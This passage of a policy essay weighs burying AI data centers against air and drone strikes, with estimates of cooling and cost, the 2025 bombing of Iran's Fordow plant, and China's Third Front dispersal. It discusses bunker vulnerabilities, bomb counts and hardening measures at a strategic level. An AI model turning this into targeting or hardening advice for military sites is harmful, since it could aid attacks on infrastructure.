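At full size, Lefdal would have about a fifth of the power of Colossus 2. For a trailing power, though, Horinger is the better comparison, and a mine like Lefdal could hold a campus the size of Horinger.

How much computing a site can support with a given amount of power depends on its chips. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) projects that a surface site in northern Norway will host 265,000 H100-equivalents on 92 MW by the end of 2026. At that ratio, and allowing for cooling, Lefdal's present 80 MW could support about 200,000, more than any site in China on Epoch AI's list. With chips as inefficient as those at Horinger, it could support only about 35,000. A state that depends on less efficient chips has to dig more tunnel and remove more heat for the same amount of computing.

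### Plans since the drone strikes

Attacks on data centers in the Gulf and Russia have prompted a number of plans for underground sites, most of them vague. In October 2026 Russia's digital ministry approved recommendations that sort data centers into three classes. The recommendations call for new sites in the top class, whose loss would disrupt government for an hour or more, to be built underground or in bunkers, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground*. Corporate data centers can stay in ordinary buildings.

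Rostelecom, the state-controlled telecoms company, is discussing an underground site with the mining company Nornickel, according to the Russian technology news site CNews (2026). Nornickel has its own power stations and experience of working underground. But its main mines are in the Arctic, and Anton Salov, who heads a Russian association of cloud providers, told Kommersant that the far north has no trunk data lines and that few specialists want to work there.

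CNews's *В России спроектирован первый подземный ЦОД* describes an Omsk developer's more ambitious plan for an underground hall with 4,200 AI racks, whose 100 MW of waste heat would warm a 160-metre tower above it. The developer puts the investment at 15.6 billion roubles, about an eighth of the usual Russian price for a 100 MW surface data center, so the plan is not good evidence of what building underground costs.

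The governor of Kemerovo, a coal region in Siberia, has suggested building data centers in exhausted open pits up to 300 metres deep. An open pit has no rock overhead, so depth alone does not protect against a drone diving into it. TechRadar's *Russia considers turning exhausted coal mines into data centers* also warns of groundwater and rock weakened by mining.

Keystone, an infrastructure fund, plans two 40 MW underground data centers next to a power plant at Be'er Tuvia, Israel, according to Globes' *Huge Crusoe Afula deal boosts Israel’s data centers sector*. The Emirati government is considering mountain sites for part of its 5 GW project. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus*, a hostile paraphrase of the Reuters report, adds that halls in old mines and mountain vaults would handle military and government work. No government or company has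 announced a gigawatt-scale underground data center.

### Floor space

The size of a frontier campus is less of an obstacle to burying it than it appears. Fortune (2026) notes that the largest AI data centers can cover millions of square feet, but companies build them where land is cheap, and the racks need little room.

If each rack draws 130 kW and takes up 10 square metres, including its share of aisles, pumps, batteries and switchgear, a gigawatt needs about 7,700 racks and 77,000 square metres, or two-thirds of the floor at Lefdal. Newer racks draw more power, so a gigawatt of them needs less space. BeBeez reports that Lefdal can already cool 300 kW racks and is designing for 400 kW.

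Less dense racks take more space, but not enough to change the conclusion. If a state's racks draw only 40 kW each, a campus with Horinger's 170 MW fits in 43,000 square metres. Tencent has already built more than 30,000 square metres of tunnel.

### Removing the heat

A gigawatt campus gives off a gigawatt of heat, and rock conducts heat far too slowly to absorb it. Removing it with air is impractical too. If the air warms by 10 °C on its way through the halls, the site needs about 83,000 cubic metres every second. Even at 10 metres a second, that much air needs an opening larger than a football pitch, which would defeat the purpose of building inside a mountain.

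Water is much better. The heat that a flow of water carries is:

heat = mass of water per second × 4,186 joules per kilogram per °C × rise in temperature

Removing 100 MW of heat with water that warms by 10 °C takes about 2,400 kilograms, or 2.4 cubic metres, of water a second. The site can discharge the warmed water to a river or the sea and draw in cold water to replace it, or pump it to cooling towers, where part of it evaporates and cools the rest. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 million joules, so removing 100 MW this way evaporates about 3,600 cubic metres a day.

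The table shows both methods at larger and smaller scales. The figures are for an assumed water speed of 2 metres a second in the pipes and an assumed limit of 3 °C on how much the warm water may heat the river.

| Heat | Flow of water | Pipe diameter, each way | River flow needed | Water evaporated in towers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 0.24 m³/s | 0.4 m | 0.8 m³/s | 360 m³ a day |
| 100 MW | 2.4 m³/s | 1.2 m | 8 m³/s | 3,600 m³ a day |
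| 1 GW | 24 m³/s | 3.9 m | 80 m³/s | 36,000 m³ a day |

A large stream and a pair of ordinary water mains are enough to cool a 10 MW underground data center. A gigawatt site needs two pipes, each as wide as a railway tunnel, and either the sea or a river that carries more water than the Thames does on average where it enters London. Engineers can build cooling on this scale, since a large nuclear reactor gives off about twice as much heat. But it limits sites to hills beside the sea or a big river, so an attacker can use a map to narrow the search.

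Cooling towers make an underground data center less dependent on a river, because a gigawatt site then consumes only about 0.4 cubic metres of water a second. The pipes stay the same size, since the full 24 cubic metres a second still has to circulate between the halls and the towers. The towers also stand in the open, as exposed as the coolers of a surface campus. Engineers can shrink the pipes by letting the water get hotter, and doubling the temperature rise to 20 °C, which liquid-cooled chips tolerate, halves both the flow and the pipes' cross-section.

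Lefdal works so well mainly because it has cold water next to its halls. The site pumps 8 °C fjord water through heat exchangers, where heat passes through metal plates from one body of water to another. According to BeBeez, the 80 MW level has twelve exchangers, each able to move 7.5 MW. Cooling a gigawatt would take more than 130.

Russian engineers disagree about whether burial makes cooling cheaper, probably because the answer depends on the water source. One expert quoted by CNews expects burial to cut cooling costs, while another told Kommersant that an underground hall turns into a steam bath and needs extra cooling equipment. A mine beside a cold fjord would probably see the savings, while a dry mine far from any river would probably need the extra equipment.

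#### When the pipes are cut

A buried site could keep a reservoir of cold water inside the mountain for use after an attack. A gigawatt campus that warmed the water by 40 °C would use 21,500 cubic metres an hour, nearly nine Olympic swimming pools. A day's supply would need a cavern larger than the server halls. The reservoir would therefore give operators time to save a checkpoint and shut down in an orderly way, but it could not keep the site running.

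A 10 MW site needs about 5,200 cubic metres of water for a day's cooling, and 500 metres of flooded tunnel would last it a week. Its generators would burn 65,000 litres of diesel a day, which the site can also store underground, although the generators need air and add heat. A small buried site can therefore run for days after an attack cuts its outside connections, whereas a gigawatt site has to stop almost at once.

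### Cost and construction time

Denis Patrikeyev of the Russian market research firm iKS-Consulting estimates that a buried data center costs 30–40% more to build than a comparable surface one, which costs 1.2–1.3 billion roubles per megawatt. He estimates that protective structures around a surface site add 5–10%, Inc. Russia reports. The extra cost of burial comes from supporting and waterproofing the rock, ventilation, gas monitoring, fire safety, lifts, and power and data lines from the surface.

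The baseline cost is uncertain. ServerNews quotes Rostelecom's president as saying that a new 100 MW data center costs about 1 billion roubles per megawatt with servers included, which is less than iKS-Consulting's average. Kommersant's sources also give a 40% premium, but they attribute it mostly to running costs rather than construction.

*Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) reports an estimate from Larry Hall, the owner of Survival Condo, that a nuclear-hardened bunker in the United States costs over $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as a surface building. That price excludes power, cooling and servers. Because dense racks need so little floor, the extra $1,000 per square foot adds only about $0.8 million per megawatt.

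For comparison, Globes' *Israel’s biggest data center to be built in Ashdod* puts the cost of a 130 MW surface data center at $1.5 billion for the building, or $11.5 million per megawatt, and $4–5 billion for the servers.

| Measure | Extra cost per MW | Share of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Protective structures on the surface, at 5–10% | $0.6–1.2 million | 1–3% |
| Burial, at Hall's price per square foot | $0.8 million | About 2% |
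| Burial, at 30–40% | $3.5–4.6 million | 7–11% |

On these figures, burying a gigawatt campus costs an extra $0.8 billion to $4.6 billion. If its chips and servers are worth $22 billion and burial would save all of them, burial pays for itself once the chance of a strike that would otherwise destroy them over the life of the campus exceeds a threshold between 4% and 21%. A state that can't buy replacements at any price should accept a lower threshold.

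Using an existing cavern can make an underground data center much cheaper. Lefdal claims, according to Capacity Media, that it spends only 40 to 50% of what an above-ground data center would cost, because the mine was already there. Lefdal sells space in the mine and Hall sells bunkers, so both have a commercial interest in their numbers. None of the estimates comes from a finished AI site on the scale of Horinger, let alone a gigawatt site, and they could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

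Building underground also takes longer. Hall expects an underground data center to take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three years on the surface. Lefdal opened two years after its owners announced it, but the space had already been dug. The first surface building at Horinger took 20 months.

Digging can be fast if several crews work at once. Fitting 77,000 square metres of floor into halls 12 metres wide takes 6.4 km of tunnel. If each crew advances four metres a day, one crew needs more than four years, but eight crews working from different points need about seven months. More starting points usually mean more entrances and more trucks hauling rock in view of satellites. Finding stable rock near sufficient power and water probably delays a project more than the digging does.

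A state can avoid much of the delay of building underground by digging before it has the chips to fill the halls, but the design may not suit later hardware. For example, a tunnel with pipes for 40 kW racks has the floor space for 300 kW racks but can't cool them. The state can also run the chips in a surface hall until the tunnels are ready and then move them, which would put them out of use for some weeks or months.

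### What belongs underground

Artem Semenikhin, an independent analyst quoted by CNews, expects underground data centers to meet only 1–3% of the Russian market's needs by 2031, with five to ten sites of 5–10 MW each. A Rostelecom manager ranks burial third, after backup copies and spreading work over distant sites. However, most customers in this market fear losing data or online services, and can buy new servers. A trailing AI power has to protect the chips themselves, so it has reason to bury a larger share of its capacity.

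The survival formula gives a rough estimate of how much it helps to bury a modest share of compute. Suppose an attacker knows every site and has a 90% chance of hitting each one. A hit has a 90% chance of destroying the chips at a surface site and a 20% chance at a buried one. If all its compute is on the surface, the state keeps 19% on average. If it buries a fifth, it keeps about 32%, and more than half of that is underground.

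Burying a fifth of China's domestic compute would be a very large project. Even a tenth of its 1.8 million H100-equivalents is 180,000, which would draw about 380 MW if the chips used as much power per unit of compute as those at Horinger. Nvidia's newer chips need much less. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* (2026) gives a site with Nvidia B200 chips 51,000 H100-equivalents on 42 MW. At that ratio, a tenth of China's compute would need about 150 MW, less than Lefdal's planned maximum. A state should therefore put its most efficient chips underground first. China's are largely Nvidia chips, many of them smuggled, and they are also the hardest to replace. Burying a tenth looks feasible within a few years if the state starts with existing caverns, and a fifth would take two or more sites of Lefdal's planned size.

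The work that most needs to continue during a crisis should go into small sites of about 10 MW that can run for days without support from the surface. These sites should also hold copies of the weights and code. With B200 chips, 10 MW supports about 12,000 H100-equivalents, enough for some 170 copies of a model that needs 70 H100-equivalents. The military and the government could keep using the state's best model while engineers reopened blocked entrances.

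A buried site of 100 MW or more is better suited to research. In peacetime its chips can run the many smaller experiments that precede a big training run, so the state doesn't pay for idle capacity. If an attack cuts off power and cooling, the experiments can wait until both are restored. The largest training runs would stay on the surface for now, because they need hundreds of megawatts in one place and very few hills have both suitable rock and a large enough river.

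## What the strikes on Iran's buried enrichment plant at Fordow showed

In June 2025 American bombers attacked a uranium enrichment plant that Iran had built inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. Iran said it built there because it expected a stronger enemy to bomb its main site and wanted something to survive. A trailing AI power might bury a data center for the same reason. The attack is good evidence of how well burial protects a site against the heaviest conventional bombs, although an enrichment plant needs far less space and power than an AI campus.

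### Why Iran built under a mountain

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations usually need 3 to 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. Iran raises the share with gas centrifuges, thin cylinders that spin a uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift to the wall. Each machine separates only a little, so a plant needs thousands of them, connected in groups called cascades.

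Iran's main enrichment plant, at Natanz, is also underground, but close to the surface. In October 2009 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, that its enemies had threatened Natanz. It said Fordow would be a "contingency enrichment plant" that would keep working after an attack (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2009).

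This explanation is probably incomplete. Iran said its atomic energy organisation received the site in the second half of 2007, but the IAEA had satellite images of construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank on nuclear weapons, told the Texas television station KVIA that Fordow began as part of Iran's crash weapons programme of the early 2000s. The institute also studied the nuclear archive that Israeli agents took from Tehran, and its *Summary of Report* cites a document in which planners expected enough weapon-grade uranium for at least one or two bombs a year.

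By either account, Iran wanted a small reserve plant that an enemy could not easily reach. The IAEA found a design for about 3,000 centrifuges in sixteen cascades, roughly a third of the number already installed at Natanz. In *Figuring Out Fordow*, the Federation of American Scientists judged the plant far too small to make commercial fuel and too small to be of much use to a weapons programme. The plant has about 54,000 square feet (5,000 square metres) of space, according to CSIS's *What Operation Midnight Hammer Means for the Future of Iran’s Nuclear Ambitions*, and is some 300 feet (90 metres) underground, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon chief* (2025).

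### How the secret came out

The Fordow plant became public knowledge before it had produced anything. Iran mentioned a new enrichment plant in a letter to the IAEA on 21 September 2009. Four days later in Pittsburgh, Barack Obama, Nicolas Sarkozy and Gordon Brown announced that Iran had been building it covertly for years (White House, *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility*, 2009). Obama said that its "size and configuration" did not fit a peaceful programme.

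According to American talking points from that month, published by the New Zealand news site Scoop, the plant was in tunnels on a Revolutionary Guard base, and only the most senior officials of Iran's atomic energy organisation knew of it. According to the same document, new information earlier in 2009 had made Washington more confident about the plant's purpose. When inspectors visited in late October, the pipes and cables were in place but no centrifuges had arrived. Iran planned to open the plant in 2011.

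From then on, the rock was Fordow's main protection, and the United States had years to study it. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in his *Second Press Briefing on Operation Midnight Hammer* (2025) that an officer at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which specialises in underground targets, was assigned to study the plant in 2009. The officer and a colleague spent more than 15 years tracking the geology, the rock the Iranians dug out, the ventilation and electrical systems, and every piece of equipment that went in or came out. They concluded that the United States had no weapon that could destroy the plant, and worked with industry to develop one.

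### The bombs and the ventilation shafts

That weapon, the GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator, is a 30,000-pound guided bomb with a heavy steel case. The B-2 stealth bomber drops it from as high as 50,000 feet, and it hits the ground faster than sound. A delayed fuse lets it burrow before it explodes. According to Scientific American, it reportedly reaches a depth of 200 feet, about 60 metres, in concrete or rock of moderate strength. If that figure is right, a single bomb dropped on the mountain would have stopped at least 30 metres above the halls.

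American planners therefore aimed at two ventilation shafts. Iran had covered the shafts with concrete in the days before the attack, apparently because it expected this. According to Caine, the planners assigned six bombs to each shaft. The first was to break the concrete cap, and the next four were to fall down the open shaft at more than 1,000 feet a second and explode inside the plant. The sixth was a spare. Caine said that all the bombs went where the planners intended, and that blast and overpressure (a sudden jump in air pressure) in the open tunnels did most of the damage.

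According to the Pentagon's official account, *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site* (Lopez, 2025), the bombs fell at about 2:15 a.m. local time on 22 June 2025. Twelve GBU-57s fell on Fordow and two on Natanz, and the Navy fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at a third nuclear complex, in Isfahan. Seven B-2 bombers took part in the strikes, which were the first known operational use of the GBU-57, according to *US strikes Iranian nuclear infrastructure with GBU-57s and TLAMs* (Wasserbly, 2025).

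Independent experts at first described the attack differently. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025), satellite images suggested that the bombs had fallen in pairs, with the first fracturing the rock so that the second could go deeper. The geophysicist Raymond Jeanloz told NPR that the plant's position under the ridge probably gave it the most protection from shock waves that the mountain could offer.

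Anyone planning a bunker needs to know where the bombs exploded. The 90 metres of solid rock above the halls may have absorbed much of the energy if the bombs exploded within it, but it would have given little protection if they exploded at the bottom of a shaft, where the blast had a direct path into the halls. Later satellite images show penetration holes where the shafts had been, which supports Caine's account of the aim but cannot show how deep the bombs went.

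### The dispute over the damage

The first damage estimates came within two days of the strikes. On 23 June the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said he expected very significant damage at Fordow because centrifuges are extremely sensitive to vibration. The next day the press reported a leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only months (CBS News, 2025). According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth* (2025), the DIA had low confidence in the assessment, which found that the strikes had probably not destroyed key components.

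The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, contradicted it on 25 June, saying that several key facilities were destroyed and that Iran would need years to rebuild them. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, spoke of obliteration on 26 June but acknowledged that nobody was underground to assess Fordow. At the same briefing, Caine confirmed only that the bombs had worked as designed and left the judgment of the damage to the intelligence agencies. On 2 July a Pentagon spokesman said the strikes had set the programme back one to two years. Around the same time, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told CBS that no one knew exactly what had happened inside the plant, but that the damage was serious and heavy.

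None of these people had seen the halls. Grossi reasoned from the fragility of the machines, while Caine relied on years of test explosions and computer models. The DIA had only a few days of intelligence. Their interests also differed. The White House had already declared complete success, and Iran had little reason to tell its enemies whether they needed to bomb again.

Some of the disagreement came from confusing damage to the plant with delay to the programme. An attack could wreck every centrifuge at Fordow and still delay a bomb by only months if Iran had kept enough enriched uranium and had spare centrifuges elsewhere. So the DIA's estimate of a short delay and the Pentagon's claim that the plant was destroyed could both be right, although the Pentagon also claimed a delay of years.

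Later evidence indicates that the plant was still out of use in November 2025. MCAC's *Iran Update* describes satellite images from July 2025 that show craters covered with soil and new roads to the impact points. In its September quarterly report, the IAEA repeated that it expected very significant damage. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, found the site almost dormant in November. Iran had briefly brought in a crane, probably to inspect the shafts, and then filled the shafts in. Soil still blocked every tunnel entrance. They noted that Iran would have to rebuild or repair the ventilation before using the plant again.

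It is still unclear how much of this inactivity is due to damage. Iran may have left Fordow closed because any repair would be visible from space and might prompt more strikes. An owner whose enemy controls the sky can lose the use of a bunker even if much of the equipment inside is undamaged.

### The missing uranium and the next mountain

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. During this war, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. Nuclear sites were attacked too, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). In mid-November 2026, almost 17 months after the first strikes, IAEA inspectors had still not returned to any of the sites bombed in 2025.

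Inspectors therefore cannot account for Iran's most valuable nuclear material. On 13 June 2025, when Israel's first attacks began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. By the IAEA's usual measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly warns against treating this figure as the current stock, because no outsider has measured it since.

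Much of Iran's enriched uranium is probably in tunnels at Isfahan. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount was there (CNA, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Tomahawk missiles had struck the tunnel entrances in 2025, but diplomats told reporters shortly before the new war that the complex seemed largely intact (Real.gr, 2026). Iran may also have an enrichment plant there. It declared one at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

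Iran has put more work into protecting its tunnel entrances. Albright and colleagues describe two thick barriers that it built in front of one entrance at Isfahan so that a missile can't fly straight in. Vehicles have to follow a curved road around them. By February 2026 Iran had buried all three entrances to the complex (Delrue, 2026, *Satellite images Show Iran Repairing and Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions*).

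Iran's deepest known new site is Pickaxe Mountain, about 2 km from Natanz. Iran said in 2020 that it would assemble advanced centrifuges there, and Albright's think tank has calculated that the halls could also hold an enrichment plant. The Media Line's *Israeli Intelligence Says Iran Hid Centrifuges at Mountain Site* puts the complex 90 to 137 metres under solid rock. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on Israeli intelligence, that Iran moved centrifuges there after the 2025 war. It is unclear whether Iran can enrich uranium at the site.

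Construction at Pickaxe Mountain sped up sharply during 2026, according to Ynet's *Iran accelerates construction at deeply buried nuclear site* (2026), and as of September the site remained untouched after both wars. Experts estimate that it could withstand the most powerful penetrating bombs. In July, Donald Trump said that the United States would "very probably" hit the area soon (Yeung, 2026, *What is Pickaxe Mountain*). Preparations for such an attack had already begun four days before the February war, when the Pentagon signed an emergency contract to repair an underground test facility in New Mexico. Trevithick (2026), in *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes*, treats further work at a test site there as a sign that a strike may be coming.

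### What the mountain bought Iran

Fordow's underground halls were so deep that only the United States could attack them. The BBC reports that Israel's penetrating bombs are thought to work to a depth of less than 10 metres. Israel bombed Iran for more than a week in June 2025 but could not reach the halls before the United States joined the attack. The American strike required years of study, a purpose-built bomb and a bomber that no other country has.

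Most of this advantage disappears for a trailing power in AI, because the leading power is the United States. China would be digging to protect its compute from the only air force that has attacked a plant like Fordow. China has much better air defences than Iran, which Israel had been bombing for nine days before the B-2s arrived, so the bombers would find it harder to reach the target. But if they did, the rock would offer about as much protection as it did at Fordow.

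Burial still limits how many sites an attacker can hit at once. The United States has 19 B-2s, and each can carry two of the bombs used at Fordow. If every aircraft flew, one wave could drop 38 bombs, enough for three sites at the twelve per site used on Fordow. A state with ten small buried sites could expect most of them to survive the first night if each needs as many bombs as Fordow did. Burial would protect them much less if two or three bombs per site are enough, or if cheaper missiles can close the entrances and cut the power.

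The strikes also suggest that a planner should assume less protection from a single buried site. In the earlier example, where a state buries a fifth of its compute, a hit had only a 20% chance of destroying the underground chips, and the state kept about 32% of its compute on average. If that chance is 60%, because the attacker knows where the shafts are and has the right bomb, the state keeps about 24%, compared with 19% if everything were on the surface.

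The American bombs went in through shafts, so the useful changes at Fordow would have been bends in the shafts, heavy doors at the bottom and separate ventilation for each hall. These would probably have cost much less than another 40 metres of depth. Jeanloz cites a 2005 study that found it cheaper and easier to dig deeper than to build a weapon that reaches deeper, and Pickaxe Mountain fits that finding, but the finding is about bombs that go through rock.

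An attacker also has easier ways to stop a buried plant than destroying it. Before the American strike, experts quoted in Gulf News' *Inside Iran's Fordow nuclear site* suggested that attacks on the entrances, shafts or power supply could delay Fordow for months. Natanz suffered this kind of damage as well as direct hits. Albright and colleagues found that its main power supply and backup generators were still out of action five months later. Iran had scattered at least 19 chillers around the complex, probably to save these hard-to-replace machines from another attack, but a plant can't run while its chillers are dispersed.

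### From centrifuges to chips

A centrifuge uses little electricity because it spins in a near vacuum. Outsiders have to estimate Fordow's power draw, but even if each centrifuge and its share of the pumps, cooling and ventilation took a kilowatt, 3,000 centrifuges would draw only 3 MW. Horinger's 170 MW is more than 50 times that, and a gigawatt campus would draw over 300 times as much.

| | Fordow | Small buried AI site | Gigawatt AI campus |
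|---|---|---|---|
| Power | About 3 MW (estimate) | 10 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Floor space | 5,000 m² | About 800 m² | About 77,000 m² |
| Width of each main cooling pipe | About 0.2 m | 0.4 m | 3.9 m |

The AI sites' floor areas and all the pipe widths rest on the same assumptions as the earlier calculations. Only the small AI site resembles Fordow. Its pipes are narrower than the bomb, which is about 0.8 metres across. A single pipe serving more than about 40 MW would be wide enough for the bomb to enter. Builders can avoid this by splitting the flow among many narrow, bent pipes, but the surface ends would still be exposed.

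Chips should withstand shaking better than centrifuges because they have no moving parts. A centrifuge rotor of the type Iran planned for Fordow turns about a thousand times a second, and a hard jolt can make it crash into its casing. Shaking can still break a server's connectors, pumps and coolant lines, but technicians could replace many of these and keep the chips. Grossi's reason for expecting heavy damage at Fordow therefore applies less to a data center, though blast and fire from an explosion inside the hall would destroy servers too.

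#### Moving the chips

Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium is easy to move because it would take up only about 130 litres as a solid compound, although safety rules require many small containers. Albright and colleagues cite a truck that left an older tunnel complex near Pickaxe Mountain on 18 June 2025, four days before the American strike, as one reason to ask whether Iran had moved some of its stock to that complex. Trump insisted that nothing had left Fordow, saying it would have been too heavy and dangerous to move, according to PBS's *Pentagon lays out details about military tactics used in U.S. strikes*. In November 2025 the IAEA believed that the uranium had not left the three main sites, though Iran may have moved it within them.

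Chips are harder to move, though a state could do it. A standard server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so a site with 100,000 of these chips has about 1,600 tonnes of servers, or roughly a hundred truckloads, before counting network equipment. Trucks could carry them away in days, but disconnecting, reinstalling and testing them would take much longer. The state would also need another building with enough spare power and cooling, as Yandex did after the drone attacks.

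Suppose moving the chips means losing six weeks of computing, and an attack that destroyed them would mean losing 30 months, the replacement time assumed earlier for a state under export controls. Moving them is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing them by more than 5 percentage points, which it easily might in a crisis like that of June 2025. But only nine days passed between Israel's first attack and the American one, enough time to move the best few thousand chips and far too little to empty a campus.

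#### Sealing them in

Iran could bury the entrances at Isfahan because uranium needs no maintenance and stays just as useful for years. Chips in a sealed tunnel stay safe, but they are useful only while they have power and cooling. If the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have, a state that switches off its chips for two years will come back with about a sixth of its former share of that stock.

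A state could also seal the entrances and keep the chips running. Microsoft tried something similar on a small scale, leaving 864 servers in a sealed steel cylinder on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and reported that they failed at one-eighth the rate of servers on land. AI servers run hotter and break more often, so a sealed hall would slowly lose capacity, but it could probably do useful work for many months. It would still depend on cables and pipes from outside.

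A model's weights are the closer match for Iran's uranium. Before the strikes, centrifuges had already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb, leaving a few hundred kilograms of material that Iran can keep in a tunnel. The weights of a finished model could just as easily outlast the campus that trained it, but the state would still need a campus to train the next model.

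## The Third Front and the cost of scattering industry

Iran put one small plant under a mountain, but from 1964 China tried to move a large part of its heavy industry into the mountains under a program called the Third Front. Its leaders feared that the United States or the Soviet Union would bomb the cities where its factories stood. No attack came, so nobody learned how well the scattered factories would have survived one, and historians know much more about what the scattering cost.

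### Why Mao moved industry inland

In April 1964 the Chinese army's General Staff reported that most of the country's industry was in fourteen big coastal cities, where air raids or a nuclear strike could destroy it. Meyskens recounts in *Mao's Third Front* that Mao Zedong responded by dividing the country into three zones. The First Front was mainly the coast, the Second Front lay behind it, and the Third Front was the mountainous interior, where the state would build a complete industrial base so that it could keep fighting if it lost the coast.

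Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues wanted instead to raise farm output and produce more consumer goods, and their draft of the next five-year plan put 70% of investment in coastal areas, according to a Chinese source cited in Naughton's *The Third Front* (1988). They gave way in August 1964, when the United States began bombing North Vietnam. Naughton describes broad support for the program among China's leaders, while Meyskens argues that Mao used the foreign threat to overcome their resistance.

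Planners had to choose sites that were "dispersed, hidden, close to the mountains, and when necessary, in caves". Factories also needed freight transport, so most of the new plants were built along railways that already existed or were under construction, according to *Industrialization from Scratch* (Fan and Zou, 2017).

The work came in two waves, one from 1964 to 1966 and another after Chinese and Soviet troops clashed on the border in 1969. It slowed in 1972, when relations with Washington improved, but the state kept paying for unfinished projects until the end of the decade. Between 1964 and 1980, the Third Front took about 40% of the national construction budget, according to Meyskens's *The Third Front Campaign*. About 15 million people worked on it, roughly a million of them from cities, and the state moved nearly 400 enterprises inland from the coast.

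Chinese accounts usually put the total cost of the Third Front at about 205 billion yuan. Meyskens's book gives 20.5 billion, which is probably a misplaced decimal point. The book also says the Third Front cost more than the First Five-Year Plan and the Great Leap Forward together, and the First Five-Year Plan alone cost more than 50 billion.

### A truck factory in the valleys

The Second Automobile Works was one of the largest projects. Planners first chose Xiangxi, in western Hunan, because it had mountains and was due to get a railway. They then worried that its valleys were not steep enough and picked Shiyan, in Hubei, where the terrain gave better cover against bombers.

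The factory's workshops stood in different valleys around Shiyan. This arrangement works badly for a truck plant because castings go to the machine shop, engines and axles go to the assembly line, and a missing part stops the line. Forklifts can move parts between workshops on one site, but moving them between valleys takes trucks and roads, and the plant has to keep larger stocks. Each valley also needs its own power, water, housing, canteen and school.

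The project drew in some of China's best people and machines. Naughton, in *The "Third Front" after Sixty Years* (2024), writes that top workers at the country's only real car factory, in Changchun, competed to go to Shiyan because they expected the new plant to be the industry's future. He points out that counting workers and machines therefore understates the program's economic cost, since the same people would have produced more if they had stayed where they were.

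Naughton also writes that the plant produced very few trucks in the mountains and that the whole enterprise eventually moved to Wuhan. This is probably too harsh. The company, now called Dongfeng, moved its headquarters to Wuhan and formed joint ventures with foreign carmakers there, but it still builds trucks in Shiyan.

### Steel, railways and an unfinished reactor

The steelworks at Panzhihua, in southern Sichuan, made more economic sense because it was near a large ore deposit. Surveyors had found the deposit during the war with Japan, when China's government retreated to the same region. Panzhihua is still an important producer of steel and titanium.

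Reaching Panzhihua was very expensive. The city needed a new railway from Chengdu to Kunming to ship its steel, and the line crossed some of the most rugged country in China. Naughton reports that 2,100 workers died building it and that crews had to rebuild many stretches to correct design errors. Engineers later abandoned about a quarter of the line for a better route, which bypasses Panzhihua.

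Other steelworks never worked as intended. An integrated mill smelts ore into pig iron and then refines the iron into steel, which is worth more. In 1985, according to the industry yearbook that Naughton cites, the mill at Jiuquan in Gansu produced 620,000 tonnes of pig iron but only 5,900 tonnes of steel. The mill at Shuicheng in Guizhou produced 500,000 tonnes of iron and 35,000 of steel. Both had to send nearly all their iron elsewhere for refining.

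The most extreme attempt at protection was Plant 816, near Fuling on the Wu River. Starting in the late 1960s, soldiers hollowed out a mountain there for a reactor that would make plutonium for bombs. The government cancelled the project in 1984, when most of the digging was finished but the reactor had never been started. By then China had been on better terms with the United States for more than a decade. A shelter that takes this long to build may not be ready until the danger has passed.

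### Where the money went

Much of the waste came from hurry. Planners expected war within a few years, so crews started building before the designs were ready. Meyskens notes that shoddy work then needed years of repairs. Remote sites also added unplanned costs. A bearing factory 80 km from the city of Tianshui turned out to have contaminated water, and lorries were still bringing in drinking water in the 1980s.

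Scattering also broke up the links between specialists. The ministry that controlled nearly all of China's scarce electronics expertise built a military electronics complex in Guizhou, far from most suppliers and customers. When the government opened Shenzhen to foreign business around 1980, some of the complex's firms set up offices there, and much of the work eventually moved there too. Suppliers, buyers and engineers were easier to find on the coast.

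In 1984 the State Council, China's cabinet, found that only 48% of Third Front projects were worth developing further, and the state abandoned the rest. If the abandoned projects cost as much on average as the others, they took about a fifth of the national construction budget over sixteen years (52% of the Third Front's 40% share). They may have been smaller than average, which would lower the figure, but many of the surviving plants also ran far below capacity or made goods in tiny, hand-assembled batches.

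A Chinese economist whose work Naughton read in 1982 thought the country had wasted 100 billion yuan on the Third Front, about half the usual estimate of total spending. Naughton concluded in 1988 that the program had done more far-reaching harm to China's development than the disruption of the Cultural Revolution, the decade of political upheaval that overlapped with it.

### Local gains and a national loss

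Later research found that places that received the factories did well. Fan and Zou studied 73 prefectures (districts of a few million people) in the Third Front region. Such a comparison is usually uninformative because companies build where they expect growth, but Third Front planners chose sites for their mountains and railways. Fan and Zou therefore compared places that had similar railway access by 1980 but had gained it at different times. Those that already had a line by 1962 received many more factories, although they had not been richer beforehand.

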